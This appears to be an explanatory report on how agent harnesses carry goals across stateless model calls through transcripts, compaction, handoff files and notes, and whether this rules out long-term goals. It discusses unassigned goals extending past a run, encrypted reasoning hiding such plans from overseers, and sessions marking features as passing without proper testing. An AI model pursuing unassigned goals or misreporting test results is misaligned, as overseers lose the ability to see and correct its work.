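# Long agent runs built from stateless model calls and external memory: do they rule out long-term goals?

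## What a stateless model call is, and what counts as a long-term goal

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running commands and checking the results. An agent can work on one task for hours or days, but the model inside it runs in short, stateless calls. In each call, ordinary software sends the model some text, and the model returns text and retains no memory of the exchange. The next call starts from whatever text the software supplies, which may be a full record of the work, a file of notes or a list of things still to do.

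A central worry in AI safety is that an AI system might pursue goals that outlast the job its users gave it. A system that steers towards an outcome months away could have reasons to mislead its overseers today that other systems lack. Stateless calls may ease this worry, because a model that keeps nothing from one call to the next seems badly placed to pursue anything for months. How much they ease it depends on exactly what the model fails to keep and on what we mean by a goal.

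### The model as a fixed function

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does so by means of its weights, the great mass of numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use leaves alone. Write θ for the weights, x for the input text and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of the output. The probability of a whole output is then

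P(y | x; θ) = p(y₁ | x; θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ)

The software draws y₁ at random from the first distribution, adds it to the text, draws y₂ from the second, and continues until the output is complete. A model call is one run of this process, from input to finished output.

"Stateless" means that the distribution depends only on x and θ. An earlier call can affect the current output only if some of its text is in x. The model maps x to a distribution, and the output text is sampled from it, so a second call with the same input may take the work in another direction. The blogger crowecawcaw, in *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, is therefore nearly right to call a model "a pure function" from text to text. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, a paper against treating language-model agents as normal agents, count the randomness of sampling as a source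 of instability separate from statelessness.

The length of x is also limited. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one call. According to *Conversation state*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, the window has to hold the input, the output, and the reasoning text that many models generate before they answer. The page's example is a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024, which has a window of 128,000 tokens. Newer windows may be larger, but text outside the window still has no effect on the call.

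### Three calls of a coding agent

The harness is the software that calls the model repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model outputs either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model outputs a message to the user.

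In Bolin's example, a user asks an agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Bolin leaves out the step where the agent edits the file, so the second call below uses the simplest version of that step.

| Call | Reads | Writes | Loses when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Standing instructions, a list of tools, file permissions, the working folder, the user's request | Some reasoning, then a command to display the README | Its internal activations, which the next call can rebuild from the same text |
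| Second | All of the above, plus the first call's reasoning, its command and the contents of the README | Some reasoning, then a command that inserts a diagram | Its activations again; the edited file stays on disk |
| Third | All of the above, plus the second call's output and the result of the edit | A message that the diagram is in place | The whole exchange, unless the harness sends it again |

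Activations are the numbers a model computes while turning its input into each new token. They depend only on the weights and the preceding text, so a later call that receives all of that text can recompute them. The serious losses come from text that the harness leaves out. If it dropped the reasoning from the second call's output, the third call would have a diagram in the file but no explanation of its shape.

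In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed. The fourth call can interpret this only because the harness sends the whole earlier exchange along with the complaint. A call also has no record of its own to check that exchange against. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide to the interface developers use to call its Claude models, a developer may write the model's supposed earlier replies by hand.

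If xₖ is the input to call k, yₖ its output and oₖ the tool's result, the basic loop sets xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + yₖ + oₖ, where + joins texts end to end. The input therefore grows with every call. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, then after 100 calls the harness has gathered 100,000 tokens but sent about five million, because each call resends all the earlier text. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before replying to the user, enough to exhaust the context window. The harness must then shorten the transcript or start again from a summary.

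### Three qualifications

Developers do not have to send the transcript themselves. OpenAI offers a stored conversation with a lasting identifier, and Anthropic is testing message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. Both keep the text on the provider's servers, outside the model. OpenAI's billing reflects this, since a developer who sends only a pointer to the previous response still pays for all the earlier input tokens. Bolin adds that Codex does not use the pointer, mainly to keep every request stateless and to serve customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data.

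The key-value cache looks more like a memory inside the model. As a model processes each token, it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, which it uses to refer back to that token when processing later ones. Providers save these results for a while to avoid recomputing them for a long transcript at every call. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, they can be reused only if the new request begins with exactly the same tokens as the old one, and a change near the start makes the saved results for everything after it unusable. Anthropic holds the saved results in memory for five minutes or an hour and then deletes them, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. Recomputing them takes time and money, but deleting them loses no information, because the same text run through the same weights gives the same keys and values. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, an older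 edition of the guide, states that caching has no effect on the model's output.

Hidden reasoning is a more serious qualification. Many current models generate long reasoning before they answer or act, and the large providers now pass this reasoning on to later calls in a form that users cannot read. In Bolin's trace, it appears as a short summary next to an encrypted string. The harness cannot decrypt this string but returns it with the next request, and OpenAI's server decrypts it. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 dropped the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation once the user sent a new message. The GPT-5.6 models carry it forward by default, but it remains unreadable, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models.

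Anthropic does much the same. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block of reasoning from a Claude model includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Developers can request a readable version, but they get only a summary written by a different model. Most current Claude models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns in context. Google returns "thought signatures" for its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* defines these as encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process, but that definition doesn't specify exactly what they contain.

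Anthropic says it encrypts Claude's reasoning to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Its help article *Preserved thinking* also points out that someone who inspects a transcript can't see private information in the reasoning. A plan in the reasoning would be hidden from that person too.

None of this adds a term to the formula, because Anthropic's server decrypts the reasoning and puts it back into the prompt, where it is part of x like any other text. The user of a hosted model sees only part of x, but the provider holds the keys and could read all of it.

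### What counts as a long-term goal

People who ask whether agents have long-term goals may mean any of four things. An agent whose task is to move a company's records to a new database can serve as an example.

An agent that completes a long task may just be competent at it. Competence here means the ability to carry out many dependent steps without losing track of the task, and an agent can be highly competent even if nothing in its behaviour suggests a goal beyond the last step.

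The agent also follows an assigned goal, an objective that a user, developer or operator gave it. The harness helps by including this goal in the prompt for every call. An agent that follows its instructions through 300 calls has shown a kind of persistence, but possibly only because the instructions were repeated in each prompt.

A goal may concern events after the run, which is the whole sequence of calls made for one task. Suppose an agent moving a company's records chooses a slower method because it will make next year's audit easier. The audit happens long after the final call. Such a goal isn't necessarily sinister, and the company may well have asked for it.

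Lastly, the agent may pursue an objective that nobody assigned, such as collecting administrator passwords that the task does not require. This objective may or may not end with the run.

How far into the future a goal extends is a separate question from who set it, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. An agent that works well for three days has shown competence and probably adherence to an assigned goal, but it has not yet shown that it has a goal extending beyond those three days. The safety worry is greatest when an agent has a goal that extends past the run and that nobody gave it.

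In this report, a long-term goal is a stable tendency to steer towards an outcome beyond the current task or run. This definition concerns behaviour and its causes, not whether a model wants or feels anything. "Steer" excludes habits. A model that puts comments in every program it writes, even where another tool will strip them out, has a habit. If it responded to the stripping by moving the same explanations to a separate file, it would be steering. "Stable" means that the tendency survives changes in wording and circumstance, so a tendency that disappeared when someone rephrased the first paragraph of the instructions would not count. Perrier and Bennett distinguish an agent's continuity within one session from its persistence across separate ones, and they observe that small changes to a prompt can alter a language model's output a great deal.

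### Where a lasting goal could sit

If a tendency is to last through many calls, something that lasts must carry it. There are three candidates.

The weights are the same in every call. If training has given a model a tendency to favor some outcome, each call has that tendency from its first token, even if nothing in the prompt indicates it.

External text is everything the harness can feed back to the model: the transcript, notes, task lists, files, and the standing instructions it inserts in each call. Encrypted reasoning also counts if the encrypted content is text, even though the user cannot read it.

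Latent state means activations that carry information forward without the model ever writing it as text. The ordinary key-value cache is a poor place to hide information, because its contents can be rebuilt from text already on record. A system could hide more by passing on activations that nobody could rebuild from the record. When a Codex transcript grows too long, OpenAI's service can replace it with a shorter list containing an encrypted item that preserves, in Bolin's words, "the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". He does not specify whether that item holds text or activations, so it is unclear whether it counts as latent state.

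### The strong claim and the weak one

The strong claim about stateless agents, that their design makes long-term goals impossible, relies on a weak inference. The argument is that an agent needs something that lasts from one step to the next to pursue a distant outcome, and that a model call leaves nothing behind in the model, so no series of calls can pursue one. But the weights stay the same between calls, and text from earlier calls is fed into later ones. Neither crowecawcaw nor Perrier and Bennett go as far as the strong claim, but both supply material for it. Crowecawcaw, a blogger, calls an agent's continuity an illusion that the harness creates. Perrier and Bennett argue that whatever persistence such an agent appears to have depends on how somebody selects and summarises its past outputs, and is not a property of the model.

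The weak form of the claim is that the design makes long-term goals either unlikely or visible, and each possibility needs different evidence. The likelihood of such goals depends on what training puts into the weights and on how well an objective is preserved when it is written down, shortened and read again a hundred calls later. Their visibility depends on whether the text that carries a goal is complete, whether it means what it appears to mean, and whether the people responsible for the agent can read it. When a hosted model returns its reasoning encrypted, its users already can't read all of that text.

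## How a run is carried from one call to the next

Once a run's transcript outgrows the context window, the harness has to drop part of it or replace part of it with something shorter. The user's request is in that transcript, so the harness's design determines whether later calls receive the request in the user's own words, in a paraphrase or not at all.

The loop itself is short:

```
transcript = standing instructions + user's request
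repeat:
    input      = transcript + any notes or task list to show again
    output     = model(input)
    transcript = transcript + output
    if output is a message to the user: stop
    result     = run the tool that the output asks for
    transcript = transcript + result
    if length(transcript) > threshold, do one of these:
        clear:    blank out old tool results
        compact:  transcript = standing instructions + summary
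        reset:    transcript = standing instructions + new prompt + handoff file
```

Everything above the length check is the loop that Bolin describes for Codex. The quality of the harness can greatly affect how well the same model performs. In a test cited in slides from UT Austin, LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, kept the model fixed at gpt-5.2-codex and changed the harness. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5 out of 100. That gain combines the effects of every change to the harness, so it doesn't isolate the effect of how long transcripts are handled.

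### Sending the whole transcript again

The simplest harness drops nothing. If each of n calls adds d tokens, call k reads about k × d tokens, and the whole run reads

d × (1 + 2 + … + n) = d × n(n + 1)/2

If each of 300 calls adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript reaches 600,000 tokens, but the model reads about 90 million tokens across all the calls. Doubling the number of calls would roughly quadruple the reading.

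Prompt caching can cut input costs by up to 90%, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI*. At that rate, 90 million tokens could cost as little as nine million would without caching. But the saving is easy to lose. InfoQ (2026) reports that an early version of Codex caused cache misses by listing some of its tools in an inconsistent order.

Caching does not enlarge the context window. A run that grows by 2,000 tokens a call fills a 200,000-token window, the limit for earlier Claude models, after 100 calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 can take in a million tokens, but a model's recall of any one detail tends to get worse as the window fills, which developers call context rot.

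Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026), a guide for developers published by Anthropic, shows how little of a long input the goal may occupy. Her test agent had to compare eight organisms used in research on ageing, reading one long review document about each. With nothing dropped, the input to the final call was 335,279 tokens. The documents made up 96% of that, and the user's request, still present word for word, made up about 0.1% (some 357 tokens).

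### Clearing old tool results

The agent could fetch nearly all the text in that run again. A harness can therefore replace the contents of old tool results with a short placeholder and keep the record of each tool call. The context for later calls still shows that the agent opened a certain file, but the agent has to reopen the file to get its contents. Clearing old results doesn't require a model call. By default, Anthropic's service starts clearing at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses.

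When He reran the task with clearing set to start at 30,000 tokens and to keep four tool uses, the largest input fell to 173,137 tokens. By the last call, clearing had removed four of the eight documents. The agent's notes on those documents remained because clearing deletes only what tools return, and the agent had written the notes as input to a note-taking tool. The log shows one mistake, just after the first clearing, when the agent recorded two empty notes before writing a proper one.

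Clearing a tool result is harmless only if calling the tool again returns the same result. Rereading a file on disk usually does, but a web page may have changed, and a slow or rate-limited service may take a long time to query again. Clearing also invalidates the cache, because it changes the early part of the prompt. Anthropic's service therefore lets developers set a minimum number of tokens to clear at a time.

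Anthropic calls this method context editing and published results for it in September 2025. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline on an internal set of multi-step search tasks. Adding the memory tool, which lets a model keep files outside the context window, raised the gain to 39%. In a separate 100-turn web-search test, context editing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed when the context ran out.

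Anthropic ran these tests internally on its own product, and its announcement doesn't include the number of tasks, the baseline score or a definition of performance. A large reduction in tokens is plausible, since the number of tokens re-read grows with the square of the number of calls. But the exact figure of 84% is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how it counted tokens for the runs that would have failed without editing.

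### Compaction

Clearing leaves the user's messages and the agent's own text untouched, and these also accumulate in a long run. Compaction shortens the whole transcript. When the transcript crosses a threshold (150,000 tokens by default in Anthropic's service), a model summarizes it, and the run continues from the summary.

Suppose the 300-call run above used that threshold and each summary came to 3,000 tokens. The run would compact four times and read about 23 million tokens instead of 90 million. Each new summary would have to cover the one before it, so anything from the first few calls would have to survive four rewritings to reach the last call. If each rewriting kept a given detail with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the detail would survive all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because a detail that seemed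 important enough for one summary will often seem important enough for the next.

In a further run of the ageing task by He, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced a transcript of roughly 330,000. She searched the summary for six details. It contained all three that were central to the task, such as the typical lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three obscure figures from the documents' appendices.

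The figures this test counted as lost were missing from the summary, but some it counted as kept may not have been there, because the test only looked for a matching string of characters. For example, about 60% of human disease genes have a counterpart in fruit flies, and the test would count that figure as kept if the number 60 appeared anywhere in the summary. The guide elsewhere gives the flies' median lifespan as 60 to 80 days, so a summary that included only the lifespan would pass.

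The instructions for writing a summary also affect what it retains. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks the model for anything that would help the work continue, including its current state, the next steps and lessons learned, but doesn't ask it to copy out the user's request. If a developer supplies other instructions, they replace the default entirely. In its example for coding agents, Anthropic asks for code snippets, variable names and technical decisions, but not the user's objective. A model will usually include the objective anyway, but in its own words.

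### Context resets and handoff files

A context reset discards the whole transcript and starts a new session, with a written handoff as the only record of the old one. Resets address a different fault from compaction. In a March 2026 post, Anthropic reports that some models begin to wrap up their work early as they approach what they take to be the end of the context window, which it calls context anxiety. This tendency was so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction wasn't enough, because the same session continued with a shorter history. Resets fixed the problem, but they used more tokens, added delay and complexity, and made the handoff critical.

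### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

The best-documented design of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), which starts by describing two failures. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop with only a short request, such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the agent tended to attempt the whole application at once. It often ran out of context partway through a feature, and the next session had to guess what the half-finished code was for. The second failure came later in a project, when a new session would see that some features already worked and declare the whole project finished.

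In both cases the agent could write the code. It lacked a reliable record of how much of the goal was left.

The harness creates that record in the first session, using a special prompt that makes the model an "initializer". The initializer expands the user's request into a list of more than 200 features. Each item describes one thing a user should be able to do, gives the steps for checking it, and starts out marked as failing. The initializer also creates a progress file, writes a script to start the application, and saves the first version of the project in git, a standard tool for tracking versions of code.

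Every later session receives a second prompt and follows the same routine:

1. Check the working folder, then read the progress file and the recent git history.
2. Read the feature list and choose the most important feature that still fails.
3. Start the application and test that its basic functions still work.
4. Build the one chosen feature and test it.
5. Save the code to git with a descriptive message and update the progress file.

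Working on one feature at a time deals with overreach, and the feature list deals with premature completion, since a session can't reasonably call the project finished while the file shows 90 failures. If a session breaks something, it can use Git to restore the last working version. Anthropic's initializer agent and coding agent differ only in their opening prompt, according to a footnote, and share the same standing instructions, tools and harness.

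The list is useful only if later sessions don't rewrite it, so the prompt lets them change only the field that records whether a feature passes, and strongly warns against removing or editing tests. Anthropic settled on JSON, a rigid data format, because the model was less likely to make improper changes to it than to an ordinary text document. Even so, sessions marked features as passing without testing them properly until the prompt told them to operate the application through a browser, as a human user would. Some bugs remained. Claude couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts through the browser tool, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

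In a demonstration of the harness on PyPI, a public library of Python software, a session takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 200 features at one per session would take between 17 and 50 hours. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic believed it had solved the problem of agent memory, but the post calls steady progress across many context windows "an open problem" and doesn't report how often either failure occurred with or without the harness. The post is good evidence that the failures happen and a reasonable account of what helped, but it can't show how much each part of the harness contributed.

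### Task lists and subagents

A task list can also work within a single session. The agent writes down its remaining steps and rewrites the list as it finishes them, or the harness inserts the current list before each call. Either way, an up-to-date copy appears near the end of the input, even though hundreds of thousands of tokens may separate the latest call from the original request. A 300-token list repeated every ten calls would add only 9,000 tokens to a transcript of 600,000.

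A task list contains steps, which are only part of a goal. For the agent moving a company's records to a new database, "convert the 2019 tables" is a good item, but it doesn't include the company's reason for the move or identify the records the agent must leave alone. If the list is the most recent statement of the task, it can easily omit a limit that isn't a step.

Subagents keep bulky work out of the main transcript. The main agent writes an assignment, a separate series of calls carries it out with its own context, and only a report comes back. If eight subagents had each read one document in the ageing task and returned 500 tokens, the main agent would have received 4,000 tokens instead of more than 320,000. But a subagent reads the user's goal as rewritten by the main agent, and the main agent reads the subagent's account of what it found.

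### What developers' products do in 2026

Current products combine these methods. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacts long sessions and then puts some of the original material back. According to Anthropic's documentation, it re-reads up to five of the files the agent read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. For a file longer than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the location. According to *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System*, an unofficial analysis of the program's code by Decode Claude, it also restores the task list and tells the model to continue.

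Compaction preserves some instructions word for word but not others. Claude Code reloads the main file of project instructions, CLAUDE.md, after compaction. Rules that apply only to certain folders enter the transcript when the agent opens a file there, and they are summarized with the rest of it. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must persist into the main file. A developer who doesn't know this could write "never change the billing records" in the billing folder's instructions and later find the agent working from a paraphrase.

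Anthropic also offers developers the parts separately. When the memory tool is on, the service adds an instruction for the model to check its memory folder before doing anything else and to assume that its context could disappear at any moment. *Memory tool* recommends using the tool together with compaction, so that important facts don't depend on the summary. In a run by He that combined clearing, compaction and memory, the agent opened its own notes on the first four organisms soon after the compaction. *Memory tool* also presents the November harness as a general pattern for software projects, in which the first session sets up the files and later sessions begin by reading them.

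Anthropic dropped context resets from a later harness and relied on automatic compaction instead, once Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up work early. Codex also compacts its transcript, but part of the result is encrypted, so users can't check how that part represents their request.

Osmani thinks, in *Long-running Agents*, that a developer can build a working version of the basic technique in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. In his view, most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes the technique recoverable, secure and observable at scale.

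### What happens to the wording of the goal

In the compaction run of the ageing task, the wording of the goal changed. Every call included the same standing instructions, which gave the agent its role as a biology research analyst. But the request itself was in the user's first message, which compaction replaced with a summary. The summary opened with "I am a biology research analyst" and then listed three phases of work, with the first marked as done. The user had asked for a synthesis contrasting "the high-throughput and low-throughput models", but in the summary this became a synthesis contrasting "both batches".

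Nothing important was lost there, but from then on the agent was following its own account of its assignment. Compaction paraphrases a goal given in the first message but leaves the standing instructions intact, so it matters where a developer puts the goal.

| Method | Keeps word for word | Paraphrases | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The request and every later correction | Nothing | Nothing, until the window is full |
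| Clearing | The request, corrections and the agent's own text | Nothing | Old tool results, including any requirements the agent read in a file |
| Compaction | Standing instructions and whatever the harness reloads | The request, corrections and reasons for decisions | Details that the summary omits |
| Reset with handoff | Standing instructions, the new session's prompt and any files left unedited | Progress and reasons | Anything that nobody wrote down |
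| Repeated task list | The steps, as the agent last wrote them | The request, as a series of steps | Reasons and limits that aren't steps |
| Subagents | The main agent's assignment | The user's request on the way down, the findings on the way up | The subagent's own transcript |

The November harness also paraphrases the goal, since the initializer expands a short request into 200 feature descriptions. But it does this only once, at the start, and later sessions are told not to change the descriptions. If the initializer misinterprets the request, every later session works from the same mistake, but a person can open the file and correct it on the first day. With repeated compaction, the wording can change at every summary, so a person who approved the first version would have to check each new one.

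## What agents write down, and what wrong notes do

Compaction summarizes whatever happens to be in the transcript. Many agents also keep notes of their own choosing, in files that a later call can open days afterwards. A note avoids the repeated rewriting that wears down a summary, but it affects the work only if four steps all succeed. The agent has to write it, the harness has to store it somewhere that lasts, a later call has to receive it as input, and the model has to act on it in that call. If each factor below is the probability that a step succeeds when the earlier ones have, then

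P(note changes an action) = p(write) × p(store) × p(retrieve) × p(use)

The product can't be larger than its smallest factor, so success at one step is little evidence that the whole process works. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out, for example, that a model with high retrieval scores can still ignore or misapply what it retrieves. The formula also holds for false notes, so anything that makes an agent better at storing, finding and following its notes also makes the mistakes in them more likely to affect later steps.

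### Choosing what to write

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026, treats a note as a prediction that a later session will need it. Anthropic used *Pokémon Red*, a video game where players earn badges by defeating gym leaders, to test how well models make this prediction. Each model had a folder where it could write and reread notes.

According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian account of the research, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files totaling almost a million characters after about 10,000 steps, and had won one badge. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had ten files, about 43,000 characters and four badges. Sonnet often opened a new file for a single battle, item or character. These files went out of date as the game moved on, and the model once spent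 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, but not its money or its position on the map, which it could read off the screen.

Each model was run only once, and the French technology writer Thomas rightly warns in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* against treating the runs as a statistical comparison. Fable 5 is also a much newer model, so nobody can tell how many of its three extra badges came from better notes.

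It is still sensible for an agent to leave out of its notes what the screen already shows. Suppose an agent always follows its notes, and that current notes are always right and outdated ones always wrong. If a fraction q of the notes is outdated, the agent is right 1 − q of the time. If it would be right a fraction b of the time without notes, the notes do net harm once q exceeds 1 − b. For a position visible on the screen, b might be 0.95, so notes would do harm once more than 5% of them were outdated. For a strategy that took an hour to discover, b might be 0.1, so notes would help until 90% were outdated. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a benchmark of how far agents rely on stale notes, tests these cases separately, with one set of tasks in which the model almost always fails without memory and another in which it almost always succeeds without it.

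### Comparing a model with itself

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of memory by running the same system with and without it. Its benchmark, CL-Bench, covers six fields, from disease forecasting to software engineering. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of product reviews whose tables and columns have cryptic names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other products. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use.

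Anthropic ran this task on two recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 and 0.644, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese news report. If Anthropic used the benchmark's own reward and few answers were wrong, memory cut Opus 5.5's queries from about five to about two and a half per question.

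That is a large gain, but on only one of the six tasks. Asawa and colleagues also report a normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves:

normalized gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window had the best average result across the six tasks, at 25.4%. The same model with a notepad that it updated every turn averaged 18.2%. ACE, a dedicated system that maintains a playbook of lessons, averaged 8.6% and had the highest cost of any system tested. Keeping the full history therefore worked better than relying on the agent's notes, but when a run is too long for the window, the alternative to notes is a summary, which also leaves things out.

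Instructions also matter, at least for weaker models. Lorica (2026) reports in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one of Anthropic's experiments. Stronger models often managed their notes better when given only a broad aim.

### Notes that never arrive

An agent can write the right note and never see it again. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) traces a clear case using ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one grid into another. The test uses 25 rules, and each comes up eight times, with gaps in between and a new grid every time, so the agent could solve a repeat at once from a saved rule but not from a saved answer. The penalty is one point for each wrong answer and each example the agent requests, and 16 points for failing the puzzle.

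The benefit of memory on fresh versions of familiar puzzles is S = (U₀ − U)/U₀, where U is the average share of the points budget that the agent uses and U₀ is that average when the researchers wipe the agent's memory before each puzzle.

GLM-5.3 Flash, running in the prime-agent harness, stored a rule in words for every puzzle. But the harness showed it only six stored entries at a time and selected them before the next puzzle was known. The model received the right rule on 40 of the 154 times a puzzle returned, so p(retrieve) was about 0.26, and even perfect writing and use could not have raised the product above that. Memory reduced the cost by 25%, compared with 44% for a much cruder program that kept the examples the model had already paid for and showed them again.

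Lenton and colleagues then ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three harnesses and found a different fault in each. In prime-agent, an entry lasted beyond the session only if the agent marked it as global. The prompt explained this rule, but the agent never marked any. The second harness, hermes-agent, loaded its saved notes every time, but they contained general advice that did not reduce the cost. The third, openclaw, never moved anything into its long-term memory.

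When the researchers told the agents to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it, the savings rose to between 62% and 72% in all three harnesses. The harnesses could evidently carry the knowledge, but they had lacked a prompt that got the model to save the right thing. These results come from abstract puzzles and mostly from small models, and some of prime-agent's built-in skills failed to load during the tests. The first author's employer also builds agent systems, though none of the three tested.

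Facts can be lost from storage even when every agent writes them correctly. In a contract-analysis task that Lorica describes, several agents updated one shared table at the same time, and only 41 of the 57 required facts survived. All 57 survived in a version that gave each contract its own page and quoted the terms word for word.

### Notes that arrive and change nothing

The software developer Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, describes a failure to apply saved lessons. Claude saved a lesson to a file after each mistake and could read the file at the start of every conversation, but the same bug still happened five times. This is one developer's experience, but researchers at Meta have studied the same problem within single runs.

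Information that should shape an agent's next action can stop doing so, even if it is still in the context window. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "behavioral state decay." For example, an agent may note a requirement early on and break it an hour later while fixing an unrelated bug, or it may retry a command that has already failed.

The proposed remedy is a second model, the memory agent, which runs beside the one doing the work. At each step it reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own notes, which hold facts about the task and a record of what the working agent has tried. It updates the notes, then either adds a short reminder to the working agent's next input or adds nothing. In one test conversation, a customer claimed Gold status with an airline, although the airline's records listed him as a regular member. Without the memory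 agent, the working agent accepted his claim and granted compensation. When the memory agent was running, it reminded the working agent to rely on the records.

Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent and tested two working models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations.

| Benchmark | Working model | Without memory agent | With memory agent |
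|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Opus 4.6's gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to two tasks, which could easily be chance. The gains for Sonnet 4.5 are more convincing, but it's less clear that memory produced them. When Wu and colleagues removed the memory bank and let Opus 4.6 advise Sonnet on τ²-Bench from recent messages alone, the score was 60.8%, against 61.2% for the full design in the same comparison, a difference of about one task out of 278. Much of the benefit may come from having a stronger model look over the work. But Wu and colleagues prefer an average that gives each type of customer service equal weight, and on that measure the full design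 scored 64.3%, against 61.0% without the bank.

Showing Sonnet the entire bank at every step did worse, at 58.6%, which suggests that an agent can miss the right note when it is shown too many others. Reminders can also do harm. The memory agent sometimes stated guesses too confidently, and a smaller model in the same role lowered average reward on a set of terminal tasks from 0.709 to 0.693 until the researchers trained it for the job.

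### The wrong side of Mt. Moon

A false note is most dangerous when all four steps work. Anthropic's example comes from a later stage of *Pokémon Red*, where the player has to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon. The entrance is on the west side of the map, and the exit toward Cerulean City is on the east. A Pokémon Center, where the player heals injured Pokémon, is next to the entrance. A player who steps off a nearby one-way ledge lands back on the road to the mountain and can't easily climb up again.

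Claude used the Pokémon Center as a landmark but wrote down that it stood on the eastern side of the cave. Qubit reports that Claude so acted, each time it left the building, as if it had already passed through the cave. It stepped off the ledge, returned and set out again with the same note. After the third fall it walked back to the previous town, and this run never reached Cerulean City.

Anthropic then had the model review the same folder of notes offline, which Anthropic calls dreaming. The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the contradiction and corrected the entry. With the corrected note, the agent went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City a little under 2,000 steps later.

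This comparison also rests on two described runs. Models sample their output, so another run with the wrong note might have got through the cave by luck. But the cause of the detour is easy to follow. The log contained the evidence against the note the whole time, while the calls that played the game kept using the note.

Other evidence suggests that agents sometimes correct such errors without a separate review. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows an agent that kept all its knowledge in a folder of notes and scripts while playing games with unfamiliar rules. The agent eventually used the record of its moves to correct its false beliefs. The most harmful errors, in three runs of one game, were beliefs that were true of one task and false of the next. By contrast, Asawa and colleagues found that leading models often kept early mistaken beliefs even after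 feedback that their answers were wrong.

Dreaming also exists as a product. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced it in May as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganizes an agent's notes. It does not change the model's weights. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it can read up to 100 past sessions and writes its results to a new memory, so the original notes remain available.

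These reviews cost money, and Anthropic advises spending it on reviewing notes that go out of date quickly or that many tasks use. Even a well-kept memory does not replace the original records. In another experiment that Qubit describes, agents spent 128 sessions building a reference work from some 350,000 company documents. A model using only the finished work met 48% of the grading criteria on 25 questions, while one that searched the documents directly met 53%. A model using both met 61%.

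### Facts that change

The note placing the Pokémon Center on the eastern side was wrong from the start, but many notes are true when the agent writes them and become false later. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), the model Qwen2.5 answered 74 questions twice, using memories of equal size. It got all 74 right when the memory contained no obsolete values. When the memory included them, it got 33 right and gave the obsolete value for the other 41. The later Qwen3 fell only to 65. All the questions came from one invented history, so the rates may differ in other settings.

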